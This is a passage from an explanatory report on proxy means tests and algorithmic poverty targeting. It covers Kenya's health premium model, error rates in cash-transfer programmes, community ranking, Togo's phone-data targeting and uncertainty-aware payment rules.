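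President William Ruto told parliament in November 2026 that 33.7 million Kenyans had registered, according to Africa Check's *What Does It Mean to Be 'On SHA'?* (2026). But registration does not guarantee coverage. When 32.2 million people had registered, only 5 million were paying premiums, Kahenda reports in *SHA enrollment hits 32.2 million but only 5 million pay premiums*. Those who do not pay risk a large hospital bill or being turned away.

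In most programmes, a household loses a benefit if the formula overestimates its living standard, but in Kenya it is charged a higher premium. It may also miss out on having its premium paid by the state, which covers the very poorest. KEMRI-Wellcome Trust's *Who Is Poor?* notes that Kenya relies on proxy means testing to identify them too.

#### How journalists rebuilt the model

Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, Africa Uncensored and The Guardian spent more than ten months on the system and published their findings in May 2026. After a dispute over disclosure, the authority gave them the list of variables and the form of the equation but not the weights. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) reports that academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction.

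The reporters obtained the 2021 survey of about 17,000 households on which the authority had trained its model. They split it into urban and rural parts, estimated the missing weights on 80 percent of the households in each, and tested the predictions on the other 20 percent. Lighthouse Reports found an R² of 0.66 for urban households and 0.46 for rural ones. Both are respectable for this method, and the rural figure is slightly better than Jamaica's.

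The model nevertheless missed 39 percent of the poorest 40 percent of households by placing them above the cutoff for that group. When the reporters narrowed the target to the poorest quarter, it missed more than half. Narrowing the target also lowered the cutoff, and a household's estimate is more likely to exceed a lower cutoff, so the second result does not mean that the very poorest were more likely to be placed above the 40 percent cutoff.

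The errors for the poorest and wealthiest households are consistent with shrinkage. The model overestimated consumption for 80 percent of the poorest households and got it right for 16 percent. It underestimated consumption for more than 60 percent of the wealthiest.

Lighthouse Reports treats the 80 percent whose incomes the model overestimated as overcharged, but an overestimate doesn't always raise the bill. The minimum payment of 300 shillings corresponds to a monthly income of about 10,900, so a household with an income of 5,000 pays 300 even if the model estimates 9,000. The reporters' check of whether households were placed in the right income band is a better guide. The model put 54 percent in the right band and nearly half of low-income households in one that was too high, so many bills were still wrong.

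Africa Uncensored illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical couple in rural Murang'a County who grow maize and have had a poor harvest. Their phone adds 2,970 shillings to their predicted income, their schooling adds 1,667 and their radio adds 1,234, while their iron roof subtracts 1,710. The model doesn't account for the harvest, and it predicts an income of 18,500 shillings a month when their actual income is 11,000. At a rate of 2.75 percent, they owe about 509 shillings (4.6 percent of their actual income) instead of 303. They would have paid 500 under the old flat fee.

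The survey also contains real households like this one. An elderly farmer and his wife in the same county told interviewers that they sometimes skipped meals. They had a covered toilet and a radio, and he had completed a year of vocational school. Under the reconstructed model, they would pay more than two and a half times what they should.

The model was worst at identifying poor households that did not resemble the typical one. It was more likely to miss a poor household if the home had electricity, the head had finished secondary school or the county was relatively well off. It was also more likely to miss poor households made up mostly of women, because such households were less often poor in the survey.

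#### A choice between two errors

Designers can shift mistakes from one group to another even when they cannot eliminate them. David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told Africa Uncensored that the government chose to assess richer households correctly even though this meant overcharging more poor ones. Khaoya reasoned that a poor person who is overcharged can appeal, but a rich person who is undercharged will never report it.

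Relying on appeals makes some sense, since an error is easier to fix when somebody reports it. But it again requires people to make a request, and that work falls to those with the least time and money. The evidence on administrative burden suggests that many of them will not appeal. An appeal also doesn't guarantee a correction. Florence Atieno, who struggled to pay her premium while pregnant, used the automated appeal line and received a refusal without a reason.

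Reweighting the errors is also difficult. Consultants from IDinsight, who had warned before the launch that the model was unfair to poor households, proposed sorting people first into low, middle and high incomes and then into finer bands. When the reporters tested this version on the survey, it put 47 percent in the right band, compared with 54 percent for the original.

#### How far the reconstruction can be trusted

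The reporters used estimated weights, so the real model may differ, for example if the authority cleaned the data differently or adjusted the predictions afterwards. But their R² values are close to those in an academic paper on the same survey. One of the paper's authors helped develop the system.

The test also used answers that trained interviewers had collected in 2021. Real applicants fill in an online form, and some will understate what they own, which would lower their bills. The authority says it draws some values from government databases to prevent this. The audit did not compare the model with any alternative, so it cannot show whether another way of setting premiums would do better.

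The authority replied within days in a statement that Bosire reports. It defended proxy means testing as an internationally recognised practice and said that the old flat fee had taken up to 5 percent of some informal workers' incomes, compared with as little as 0.17 percent for high earners. It acknowledged that no model is flawless and pointed to subsidies for the poorest, payment by instalments and the right to a review. Nyambura (2026) reports in *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums* that the authority has also promised to refine the tool as more household data comes in.

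Its main evidence was that 92 percent of informal households receive a bill of 850 shillings or less, with 45 percent billed between 300 and 500 and 47 percent between 501 and 850. People Daily's *Africa Uncensored demands more answers from SHA After exposé* (2026) reports the journalists' reply that this did not refute their findings. They were right, because a low bill can still be too high for the household that receives it. The couple in Murang'a, whose bill was 509 shillings, would be among the 92 percent.

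A formula that pulls everyone's estimate towards the middle would also bunch the bills in a narrow range, as they are here, although informal incomes may really be that close together. The authority could check by measuring what a new sample of registered households consumes and comparing that with their bills.

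## How often do proxy means tests leave out the poor?

In theory, a proxy means test aimed at the poorest fifth of households typically misses about half of them, and one aimed at the poorest tenth misses around 60 percent. Actual programmes vary much more, and the worst miss nearly all their intended recipients.

In *Targeting the Poorest*, a study for the Australian government's aid agency, Kidd and Wylde (2011) tested proxy means formulas on household surveys from Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda and Sri Lanka. Each simulated programme had as many places as intended recipients, so the share of intended recipients left out equalled the share of places given to other people. They repeated the test for programmes of different sizes.

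Hanna and Olken (2018), in *Universal Basic Incomes versus Targeted Transfers*, ran a similar test for Indonesia and Peru, but built their formulas on half of the households and checked them on the other half. At the cut-offs they judged best, they report that the formulas wrongly included 7.4 percent of better-off households in Indonesia and 6.4 percent in Peru. These households made up about 26 percent of recipients in each country.

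The table adds three cases in which interviewers went out and scored people. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) describes the first, a village trial in Indonesia, and quotes World Bank estimates for the second, an Indonesian cash programme called BLT. *Exclusion by design* (Kidd, Gelders and Bailey-Athias, 2017) calls the third, Georgia's Targeted Social Assistance, one of the most accurate programmes of this kind. All the figures measure poverty by consumption, and the final column gives the exclusion error of a lottery with the same number of places.

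| Place | Type of test | Intended recipients | Coverage | Exclusion error | Inclusion error | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Indonesia, Rwanda, Sri Lanka | Survey data | Poorest 5% | 5% | 64–75% | Same | 95% |
| The same four | Survey data | Poorest 10% | 10% | 57–71% | Same | 90% |
| The same four | Survey data | Poorest 20% | 20% | 44–55% | Same | 80% |
| The same four | Survey data | Poorest 30% | 30% | 35–43% | Same | 70% |
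| The same four | Survey data | Poorest 40% | 40% | 27–38% | Same | 60% |
| Indonesia | Survey data | Below 1.5 times the poverty line (33%) | 19% | 58% | 26% | 81% |
| Peru | Survey data | Below the poverty line (28%) | 18% | 52% | 26% | 82% |
| Indonesia, village trial | Field trial | Poorest 30% | 30% | 51% | About the same | 70% |
| Indonesia, BLT, 2005–06 | Working programme | Poorest third | About a third | 47% | 45% | 67% |
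| Georgia | Working programme | Poorest 15% | About 15% | About 50% | – | 85% |

### Why a narrower target produces more errors

Suppose a district has 1,000 households and uses a formula with an R² of 0.5, which is typical for this method. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier to calculate shrinkage, a programme with 400 places for the poorest 400 households would give about 120 places (30 percent) to households outside that group. With 100 places for the poorest 100, it would give about 53 percent to households outside the group.

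When the programme is smaller, the chance that a household outside the intended group gets in by mistake falls from 20 percent (120 of 600) to about 6 percent (53 of 900). But these households now outnumber the intended ones by nine to one, up from 1.5 to one, so they take more than half the places.

Real formulas do somewhat worse than this among the very poor. The formula for Bangladesh had an R² of 0.56 but still missed 61 percent of the poorest tenth. Kidd and Wylde found that scores barely differ among the poorest households, so they provide little basis for ranking them.

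The formulas in the table select households more accurately than a lottery would. They reach roughly three to four times as many intended households at 10 percent coverage, and less than twice as many at 40 percent. Kidd and colleagues think it reasonable to call the method a lottery, but that overstates its inaccuracy. The error rate rises as programmes shrink mostly because a smaller group is harder to pick out.

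When the cut-off is a fixed sum of money, shrinkage leads the test to exclude more poor people. Brown and colleagues' results from nine African countries fit this pattern. Standard proxy means tests helped to filter out people who weren't poor, but also excluded many poor people, which reduced the effect on poverty.

All these tests treat the consumption that households report in surveys as accurate. *A very poor means test?* finds that misreporting increases errors by 10 to 34 percent when a test uses the $1.25-a-day poverty line. Misreporting makes little difference when the target is a share of the population, such as the poorest 30 percent, because it hardly changes the ranking of households. Most of the table uses such targets.

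### What goes wrong in the field

A proxy means test leaves out poor households that are never assessed. In Lusaka, the capital of Zambia, interviewers took so long to locate homes that they often managed only three a day, and they ran out of time before they could visit many others. In urban Mexico, households had to register instead, and 51 percent of those eligible did not.

Interviewers also record answers incorrectly. The research institute SMERU checked Indonesia's 2011 survey and found errors in 14.7 percent of answers overall and in more than 37 percent in one area. During a pilot in Pakistan, interviewers went inside only 31 percent of homes, although the main argument for the method is that officials can see things such as the roof and refrigerator themselves.

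Some of the mistakes are deliberate. When independent interviewers in Cambodia revisited households, they found that local interviewers had made more than 90 percent of the households look poorer than they were, possibly to bring more money into the village. The Palestinian social affairs ministry estimated that half of households had given false answers to its first survey. Truthful answers can also hurt a household's chances. Residents in Zambia told Kidd and colleagues that some families had taken broken refrigerators and televisions from rubbish tips to use as ornaments, and that these had counted against them in the test.

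Bad administration doesn't always leave out more of the poor, so its effects can't simply be added to the errors in the formula. In Mongolia, the formula was expected to miss 42 percent of the intended recipients. In practice, the programme missed only 21 percent, because it was so loosely run that it let in far more people than planned. Its inclusion error rose from 38 to 57 percent. Kidd and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good evidence on how much fieldwork changes overall accuracy, though they expect the effect to be large. BLT's exclusion error of 47 percent is not much above the 35 to 43 percent found in tests on paper for a programme of similar size, but BLT is only one programme, and neighbourhood leaders helped to draw up its lists.

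### How quickly a score goes out of date

A household's score can be correct on the day of the interview and later go out of date. Kidd and colleagues followed Ugandan households that a formula had correctly placed in the poorest fifth in 2011. Two years later, only 55 percent would still have been correctly selected. About 38 percent were no longer in the poorest fifth, and 21 percent had scores above the cut-off, with some households in both groups. Part of this change may be noise, since a survey can fall in an unusually good or bad month for a family, but a programme that kept its 2011 list would have lost much of its accuracy.

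Pakistan's main cash programme relied for years on a 2009 survey. Of its beneficiaries, 22 percent were poor in 2011, 2013 and 2014, while 20 percent were not poor in any of those years. Nearly 60 percent were poor in one or two of them, so whether the programme was right to pay them depends on the year.

New surveys cost little compared with the benefits they help allocate, but governments put them off because they look expensive. Indonesia's cost about $60 million in 2011 and $100 million in 2015. Hanna and Olken put the cash budget in their Indonesian example at $1.83 billion a year, so even a $100 million survey every year would take only about 5.5 percent of it.

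More frequent surveys would not catch every change, because a family can lose its income and keep its house. In Zambia, Kidd and colleagues met a couple in their eighties who looked after a disabled son of about 60 and had almost no income. The test had rejected them, almost certainly because they still lived in the brick house with a concrete floor that they had built when they could work. An asset formula would give them much the same score however often they were surveyed.

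### The record of working programmes

Kidd and Athias (2020), in *Hit and Miss*, used national surveys to check how well 42 schemes in 25 low- and middle-income countries reached their intended recipients. They looked separately at 25 programmes and registers aimed at the poorest quarter or less of a group such as families with children. Twelve of these missed more than 70 percent of their intended recipients, including five that missed more than 90 percent.

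The programmes with the best and worst results in that group don't use proxy means tests. Brazil's Bolsa Família, which missed 44 percent, applies a simple means test and gives each municipality a quota of places. In Rwanda's VUP, which missed 97 percent, communities choose the recipients. Among the schemes that do use a proxy means test, Kidd and Athias rate Peru's Juntos the most effective for its size, with an exclusion error of 46 percent. Guatemala's Mi Bono Seguro missed 96 percent.

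The wide gap between two programmes that use the same method suggests that exclusion depends heavily on how a government runs the test and how many places it funds. Kidd and Athias accept that undercoverage explains some of the exclusion in the smallest schemes.

Other figures need similar care. Kidd and colleagues cite Indonesia's PKH programme as excluding 93 percent of the poorest 5 percent, but that number comes from the home-visit villages in the later experiment on applications, where interviewers never gave most households the full test. The usual figures for Mexico's Oportunidades, which covered about a fifth of the population, are an exclusion error of 70 percent and an inclusion error of 36 percent. These errors should be equal if the programme had as many places as intended recipients, so the figures must rest on different definitions or on a smaller programme than the one described.

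In northern Kenya, however, the Hunger Safety Net Programme did not do much better than a lottery. It missed 62 percent of the poorest 26 percent of households, while selecting 26 percent of households at random would have missed 74 percent of that group.

### Letting the neighbours decide

Neighbours know about the illness or the lost job that a formula leaves out. They may also favour their friends. Alatas and colleagues tested both possibilities in 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods of about 54 households each, where the government gave out a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. It fixed the number of recipients in advance and assigned one of three methods at random:

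- The government scored households with a proxy means test.
- Residents met and ranked everyone from richest to poorest, and the poorest got the money.
- Residents made the ranking first, and the government then gave the proxy means test only to households near the bottom.

Judged by consumption, with a poverty line of $2 a day adjusted for local prices, the formula was slightly more accurate, misclassifying roughly 30 percent of households compared with about 33 percent for the other two methods. This 30 percent is consistent with the 51 percent in the table, because a test that misses half of the poorest 30 percent wrongly excludes about 15 percent of all households and wrongly includes about as many. The communities did at least as well as the formula in finding the very poorest. Simulations for a programme of typical size showed no significant difference between the methods in their effect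 on poverty.

Residents preferred to decide for themselves. Neighbourhoods that did their own ranking produced 60 percent fewer complaints than those with the formula, asked for fewer changes to the list and had less trouble handing out the money.

The feared favouritism did not appear, at least here. In half of the neighbourhoods that ranked households, only local leaders attended the meeting, and error rates were no higher than in the other half. Whatever their income, leaders and their relatives were less likely to get onto the list than under the formula. Boredom was a bigger problem. The researchers randomised the order in which the meeting discussed households, and residents ranked the early ones more accurately than the formula did but became less accurate as the evening went on.

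Residents also seem to have defined "poor" differently from the government. They ranked widows as poorer than other people with the same consumption, and generally gave more weight to a household's ability to earn. Their rankings matched people's own views of how well off they were more closely than the formula's did. Some of what counts as error in this experiment is therefore disagreement with the government about who should get the money.

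Ranking also cost less, at $65 per village, compared with $146 for the formula and $166 for the combination. With residents' time included, the costs were $110, $153 and $213. The combination cost the most and was no more accurate than ranking alone.

Results from a one-off payment of $3 are a weak basis for a national programme. Larger sums give leaders more reason to interfere, and Hanna and Olken warn that people might start to hide income from their neighbours. A village meeting also can't compare its poorest family with the poorest in the next village, so somebody else has to decide how many places each village gets. The results of national schemes in which communities choose the recipients range from fairly good to terrible. Kidd and Athias found an exclusion error of 49 percent for Vietnam's register of poor households and 81 percent for Ethiopia's main safety net, as well as the 97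 percent in Rwanda.

### How arbitrary is the selection?

Besides objecting to the number of mistakes, critics say that chance largely determines which poor households get in. The best evidence for this comes from choices that analysts make before the interviews begin.

One such choice is how much to assume a child consumes compared with an adult. Kidd and Wylde built some formulas that counted each child as a full adult and others that counted each child as half an adult. The overall error rates hardly changed, but in Bangladesh more than 16 percent of the target households got a different result. The treatment of blank survey answers mattered as much. In Sri Lanka, treating a blank about land as "no land" instead of as missing changed the result for 20 percent of households in the poorest tenth. Reasonable analysts could disagree about either choice, and a family excluded because of one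 would never know about it.

Hanna and Olken, who defend targeting, found a similar result when they compared each household with others whose true consumption was within five percentiles of its own. At mid-range cut-offs, the formula treated these similar households differently about 30 percent of the time in Indonesia and 20 percent in Peru.

People in the affected communities notice these errors. Kidd and colleagues quote residents in Nicaragua who attributed their neighbours' selection to God or a random draw, and report that protests broke out in about 30 percent of villages when Indonesia rolled out BLT. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in that programme, according to Alatas and colleagues. Appeals seldom help. In the Philippines, a rejected family can only ask for another interview, which will probably produce the same score.

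But selection is much less arbitrary between poor and comfortable households than among poor ones. In Rwanda, Kidd and colleagues found that 75 percent of the households a formula placed in the poorest fifth were in the poorest 40 percent. With places for only a fifth of the population, even a flawless formula would have left out 50 percent of that poorest 40 percent. Kidd and colleagues object that this one left out 63 percent. Their description of the test as a rationing device is better supported than this objection, since most of the exclusions follow from the number of places.

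### The same budget, spread over everyone

If rationing is the problem, a government could instead give benefits to everyone in a category, such as all children or all old people, as Kidd and Athias favour. All four universal schemes in their review missed less than 10 percent of intended recipients, and Georgia's old-age pension and Mongolia's child benefit missed less than 2 percent. South Africa, which uses a simple means test to keep out the better-off, missed 8 percent of the intended old people and 13 percent of the intended children.

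These figures make the schemes look more effective against poverty than they are. Kidd and Athias measured each scheme only against the category of people it was meant to cover, so the Georgian pension's exclusion error doesn't count a destitute, childless couple in their forties. Exclusion errors also don't measure how much anyone received.

The amount is what matters to Hanna and Olken. They fixed the budget, moved the cut-off and recalculated the payment each time. To compare the outcomes, they added up a measure of each household's welfare:

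U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

Here yᵢ is the household's income per person, bᵢ is its benefit, and ρ sets how much more a dollar is worth to the poor. They used a ρ of 3, which makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to a household with half the income. Values of 1 and 5 led to similar conclusions.

For Indonesia, the best programme by this measure paid about 19 percent of the population. Suppose that there are 1,000 households, 330 of them in the target group, and $10,000 a month to give away. Applying Hanna and Olken's error rates gives this comparison:

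| | Paying those the formula selects | Paying everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Households paid | 188 | 1,000 |
| Payment to each | $53 | $10 |
| Target households paid | 138 of 330 | 330 of 330 |
| Money reaching the target group | About $7,360 | $3,300 |

Paying everyone saves the cost of the targeting survey, which is only about 0.8 percent of the budget in Indonesia, or 8 cents per household in this example. The formula gets more than twice as much money to the target group but gives nothing to 192 of the group's 330 households, an exclusion error of 58 percent. Critics would call that a failure, but it is part of the recommended design because, by Hanna and Olken's measure, the larger payments to some of the poor outweigh the loss to the rest.

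The simulation assumes that interviewers find everyone and record every answer correctly, that the scores are up to date and that everyone who qualifies takes the money. Real programmes do worse, but they still give the poor a larger share than equal payments would. BLT sent 45 percent of its money to the wrong households and 55 percent to the poorest third, who would have got 33 percent from equal payments.

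The welfare measure also gives no weight to unfairness as such. If one of two equally poor neighbours gets $53 and the other gets nothing, the measure counts the second only as a household with a low income. It also leaves out the resentment, the protests and the resignations of village officials.

The fixed budget is the most contestable assumption. Hanna and Olken themselves note that voters may pay more for a programme that benefits them. By the figures in the table, a universal payment would need a budget about 2.2 times as large to get the same total to Indonesia's target group, or about 1.7 times as large when compared with BLT's actual record. Kidd and colleagues think governments should find this money, and argue that targeting looks necessary because of the wish to keep taxes and spending low. Their argument has support from the World Bank, which wrote in 2015 that pressure for better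 targeting comes more often from a desire to cut costs than from a desire to help the poor.

A universal payment would be hard to fund, however. Rich countries can pay everyone and recover the money from the well-off through income tax. But 87.5 percent of working people in Indonesia and 79 percent in Peru earn too little to pay income tax, so households far above the poverty line would keep the payment, and a small group of taxpayers would have to bear much of the cost.

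The two sides also consider different alternatives to proxy means tests. Hanna and Olken compare targeting with a payment to every household, while Kidd and his co-authors mostly want pensions and child benefits. A child benefit costs less than paying everyone, and officials can check a child's age more reliably than a family's consumption. But a child benefit would miss poor households without children, and their number varies by country. A fair comparison would give a child benefit and a proxy means test the same budget in the same country, and count the childless poor among those the child benefit excludes.

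## Do machine learning and new data reduce the mistakes?

Machine learning and new data reduce some mistakes, though in most tests the gains have been modest. A government can replace the linear formula of a proxy means test with a better algorithm and keep the same survey answers. It can add new data, such as phone records, satellite images or other agencies' registers. Or it can keep its predictions and change the rule that turns them into payments. Most research has focused on the predictions, although a new payment rule costs little and may help as much.

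### The same survey with a better algorithm

A linear formula gives a radio the same weight in every household. Machine-learning methods can let the weight depend on other traits, so a radio can count for more in a remote village than in a town. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts households by a series of yes-or-no questions.

This flexibility did not help in southern Bangladesh. In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tried several algorithms on the same 45 traits of about 5,000 households and measured what share of the poorest 21 percent each one found. Ordinary linear regression found 51 percent, LASSO (a version that shrinks or drops weak traits) found 52 percent, and a random forest found 48 percent.

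Results from Latin America look better. Inclusion and exclusion errors fell from around 30 to 24 percent in Costa Rica and from around 38 to 28 percent in Colombia. Costa Rica therefore reached about 60 more of every 1,000 households it meant to reach. But the new models in both countries also used new data, which probably accounts for most of the improvement.

A complicated model may add little even with plenty of data. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, used administrative records to predict how long German jobseekers would stay unemployed. A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper was only 1 to 8 percent worse than a far more complex model at finding the people at highest risk.

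The likely reason is that no algorithm can recover an illness or a failed harvest that the data left out.

### How Togo turned phone use into a poverty score

In April 2020, Togo's government launched Novissi, a cash programme for people who could not work because of the Covid-19 lockdown. The government had no register of households' living standards, and its last census, in 2011, did not include questions about wealth. It did have a voter roll that listed people's homes and occupations, so the first phase paid informal workers in and around Lomé, the capital, about $20 a month. This phase reached roughly 510,000 people.

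That rule was quick to apply but identified poor people badly. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, calculated that a national programme using the rule would miss 76 percent of the poorest 29 percent, more than a lottery would miss.

For a second, rural phase, the government worked with these researchers and the charity GiveDirectly. They first used satellite images to choose places. A public dataset already estimated the wealth of every 2.4-kilometre square in Togo, and they used it to rank the 397 cantons, the country's smallest administrative units. The government picked the poorest 100.

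They then scored individual phone subscribers:

1. Interviewers phoned 8,915 subscribers in September 2020 and asked about their households and possessions. A proxy means test turned the answers into an estimate of each household's consumption.
2. Togo's two phone companies supplied records of calls, texts, data use and mobile-money payments. These showed who contacted whom, when and through which mast, but not what anyone said.
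3. From the records, the researchers calculated roughly a thousand measures for each subscriber, such as the number of contacts, the places visited and the mobile-money balance.
4. An algorithm called gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees and uses each to correct the errors of the earlier ones, learned which patterns of phone use went with low estimated consumption.
5. The researchers applied the result to every subscriber on both networks.

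The scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the survey-based estimates (an R² of about 0.17). Much of this came from geography, since scores based only on where people made their calls had a correlation of 0.35.

The programme could pay 29 percent of the people who registered, so the researchers checked how many of the poorest 29 percent each method would miss:

| Method | Rural programme | Whole country (simulated) |
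|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Proxy means test with a full registry | – | 37% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |

In the rural programme, the phone scores did better than every alternative the government could have used. Across the whole country, they did only slightly better than targeting poor cantons and slightly worse than paying farm workers. A proxy means test would have missed far fewer people, but Togo would have had to interview every household to use one. The test's 37 percent figure is also a best case, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same fresh survey.

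The paper's summary says that phone data reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with geographic targeting. These are relative reductions, from 52 to 50 percent and from 67 to 53 percent. The smaller reduction comes from the national simulation, although the review *Poverty Mapping* (2026) attributes the whole range to the rural programme.

The 53 percent is probably too favourable. The phone survey did not measure consumption, so the researchers compared the scores with the proxy means test formula used to train them. That formula explains about 48 percent of the variation in consumption nationwide, and a version fitted to rural areas explains only 17 percent. A phone score that matched the formula perfectly would repeat its mistakes. The evaluation also left out people without phones, who could not have received the money anyway.

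The scores also go out of date. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the right people fell by 10 to 14 percent, nearly as much as the method had gained over geographic targeting.

### People in Togo still had to register

Despite its technology, Novissi was a request-driven programme. People received money only after dialling in from a mobile phone and entering a voter number. A basic phone was enough, but in rural areas only 33 percent of women had one, compared with 71 percent of men. According to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021), people had registered 485,977 SIM cards by August 2021.

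About 40 percent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register. Of those who tried, 72 percent succeeded, after an average of four attempts. By rough arithmetic, 40 of every 100 poor voters would have tried, 29 would have succeeded, and the model would have selected about 14. The steps are not independent, so the true figure could differ, but registration seems to have excluded more poor people than the algorithm did. Even a perfect model would have selected at most 29.

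The phone scores also covered people who never registered. Aiken and colleagues estimate that about 174,000 voters in the eligible cantons fell below the poverty threshold, but only about 70,000 registration attempts came from phones with scores below it. The phone companies could in principle have sent a text message about the programme to those who had not tried to register, which would have been a mild form of proactive allocation.

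### Phones, surveys and neighbours in Bangladesh

Novissi could not show how phone scores compare with a survey or a village meeting in the same place. A later GiveDirectly programme in Cox's Bazar, in southern Bangladesh, could. It paid about $300 each to 22,000 households in 2023, and Aiken and colleagues tested several ways of finding the poorest 21 percent there:

| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found |
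|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% |
| Ten-question scorecard | 42% |
| Phone records and machine learning | 32% |
| Neighbourhood meeting | 26% |
| Lottery | 21% |

The phone model used 1,578 measures of each subscriber's behaviour and still did worse than ten questions about the household. This was partly because the area is small and fairly uniform, so location, which had been so useful in Togo, helped little. Lack of phones was a minor problem, since only 4 percent of households had none and they were no poorer than the rest.

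The meetings did much worse than those in the Indonesian experiment. Some of the apparent error may be disagreement about who is poor, since residents favoured widows, as they had in Indonesia. Respondents were 35 percentage points more likely to call the meetings fair than to call the phone method fair, even though the meetings had given out only about $9 per household. That comparison is weak because nobody had explained the phone method to them.

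The algorithm generally did no better with both the survey answers and the phone records than with the survey alone. In *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026) found something similar with linked registers in Germany when they added one group of records at a time to a model of long-term unemployment. Most of the benefit came from records of a person's past dealings with the employment agency. Linked registers are more useful when they contain the fact that determines eligibility, such as current earnings.

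Once a model exists, scoring another household from phone data costs almost nothing, while a short survey typically costs about $4 per household. To see when this saving outweighs the lost accuracy, Aiken and colleagues used Hanna and Olken's welfare measure and expressed each method's benefit as a share of what perfect, free targeting would achieve.

In Bangladesh, where surveys cost an unusually low $1.25 each, the survey method achieved 58.5 percent of the ideal benefit, compared with 45.1 percent for the phone method. The survey method did better even though it left $229 for each recipient instead of $236. In Togo, assuming the usual cost of $4 per survey, the phone method did slightly better, by 68.1 percent to 65.7 percent.

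The choice between a survey and phone data depends mostly on the programme's budget divided by the number of households it has to assess. At the usual survey cost, phone data is the better choice below about $15 per household on the Bangladeshi figures and below about $51 on the Togolese ones. Of 95 countries, 66 spend enough on cash assistance for the survey to be better under both thresholds, and only 10 spend so little that phone data is better under both. These thresholds assume a single round of payments. A government that uses one survey for several years spreads its cost, though the answers get older.

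### Payments that allow for uncertainty

Some programmes pay more to households in greater need. The obvious method is to treat every prediction as exact. The programme subtracts the same amount from each household's predicted shortfall from the poverty line and pays the household the rest of that shortfall, if any. It sets the amount so that total payments fit the budget. A household whose predicted shortfall is a dollar larger than another recipient's gets a dollar more, however uncertain the predictions are.

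*Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (Yamin, 2026) proves that this wastes information. Yamin measures a payment rule by the squared distance between the poverty line and each household's income after the payment. With the same predictions and budget, another rule always does at least as well by this measure, and does better for some patterns of income.

The largest predicted shortfalls are often large partly by chance. Yamin's alternative, called empirical Bayes, pulls each estimate towards what is usual in the population, and pulls harder when the estimate is less certain. If true shortfalls follow a bell curve, the adjustment is:

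adjusted shortfall = w × predicted shortfall + (1 − w) × average shortfall

w = variance of true shortfalls ÷ (variance of true shortfalls + squared standard error)

The standard error measures how uncertain a prediction is. In this invented example, true shortfalls average $20 with a standard deviation of $20, and the programme has $30 for three households:

| | Household A | Household B | Household C |
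|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted shortfall | $60 | $60 | $45 |
| Standard error | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Payment if predictions are treated as exact | $15 | $15 | $0 |
| Adjusted shortfall | $52 | $40 | $40 |
| Payment after adjustment | $18 | $6 | $6 |

Household B loses money because its prediction is unreliable, and household C, which would have received nothing, now gets as much as B. Yamin's full method estimates the distribution from the predictions instead of assuming a bell curve.

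In simulations with surveys from nine African countries, this rule reached about 1.8 times as many poor people on the same budget as the ordinary rule, which treats predictions as exact. It achieved 24.5 percent of the improvement that perfect knowledge would allow, compared with 14.6 percent for the ordinary rule. Keeping the ordinary rule but replacing the linear formula with XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, achieved 20.7 percent, so the better algorithm helped less than making better use of the linear formula's predictions.

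The figure of 1.8 is easy to overrate, because many of the additional people get money that the ordinary rule would have concentrated on fewer households. The new rule closed the same amount of the poverty gap with 6.7 percent less spending, which is a more cautious measure of the improvement. Most programmes pay every recipient the same sum, which leaves less to adjust. Yamin extends the method to fixed payment amounts, but the headline results are for payments that can take any value.

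The adjustment also does not identify a family whose harvest failed. Yamin's standard errors measure how precisely a survey estimates the average income of households with given traits, not how far one family's income may be from that average.

### Sending doubtful cases to a survey

A programme can also decline to rely on predictions that are too uncertain. *Beyond Point Predictions* (Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this. Its model uses satellite images to predict the average wealth of African neighbourhoods, on a scale from 0 to 100 based on possessions and housing. The model's R² of 0.75 is near the top of the range for this kind of work.

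Even so, the typical prediction was imprecise. A range that would contain the true value 90 percent of the time usually spanned about 29 points. For an average neighbourhood, that would run from 18 to 47, or from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with televisions and refrigerators. When the model simply sorted neighbourhoods at a poverty line of 20, it placed 20 percent of the poor ones above it.

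The authors' procedure, called SAFE, starts from the exclusion error that the programme is willing to accept, for example 5 percent:

1. The programme surveys a sample of neighbourhoods and compares their true wealth with the model's predictions.
2. Looking only at those that are truly poor, it sets an upper cut-off so high that the model would place no more than about 5 percent of them above it.
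3. It excludes every neighbourhood in the country that scores above that cut-off.
4. It pays neighbourhoods that score clearly below the poverty line without further checks, and sends interviewers to the ones in between.

A second cut-off separates the neighbourhoods that get paid directly from those that get a visit. Visiting more neighbourhoods uses up money, but visiting fewer sends more aid to places that do not qualify. SAFE picks the balance that should leave the most aid for each eligible neighbourhood.

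In simulations for 17 countries, SAFE delivered more aid per eligible neighbourhood, on average, than any other workable method, whether the accepted exclusion error was zero or 30 percent. The comparison with a full survey was uneven, however, because Pettersson and colleagues set each budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, which would have left no money for aid. A programme with a larger budget would gain less from skipping survey visits.

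The guarantee holds only if the sampled neighbourhoods resemble those where the programme will use the model, so the programme needs new surveys as conditions change. It also holds only on average across a country, so the 5 percent could fall mostly on one region or ethnic group. And because SAFE assesses whole neighbourhoods, it does not help a destitute family in a better-off one. According to the paper, the same procedure could work with other data, such as phone records, but the paper does not test it on households.

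### A better model or more places?

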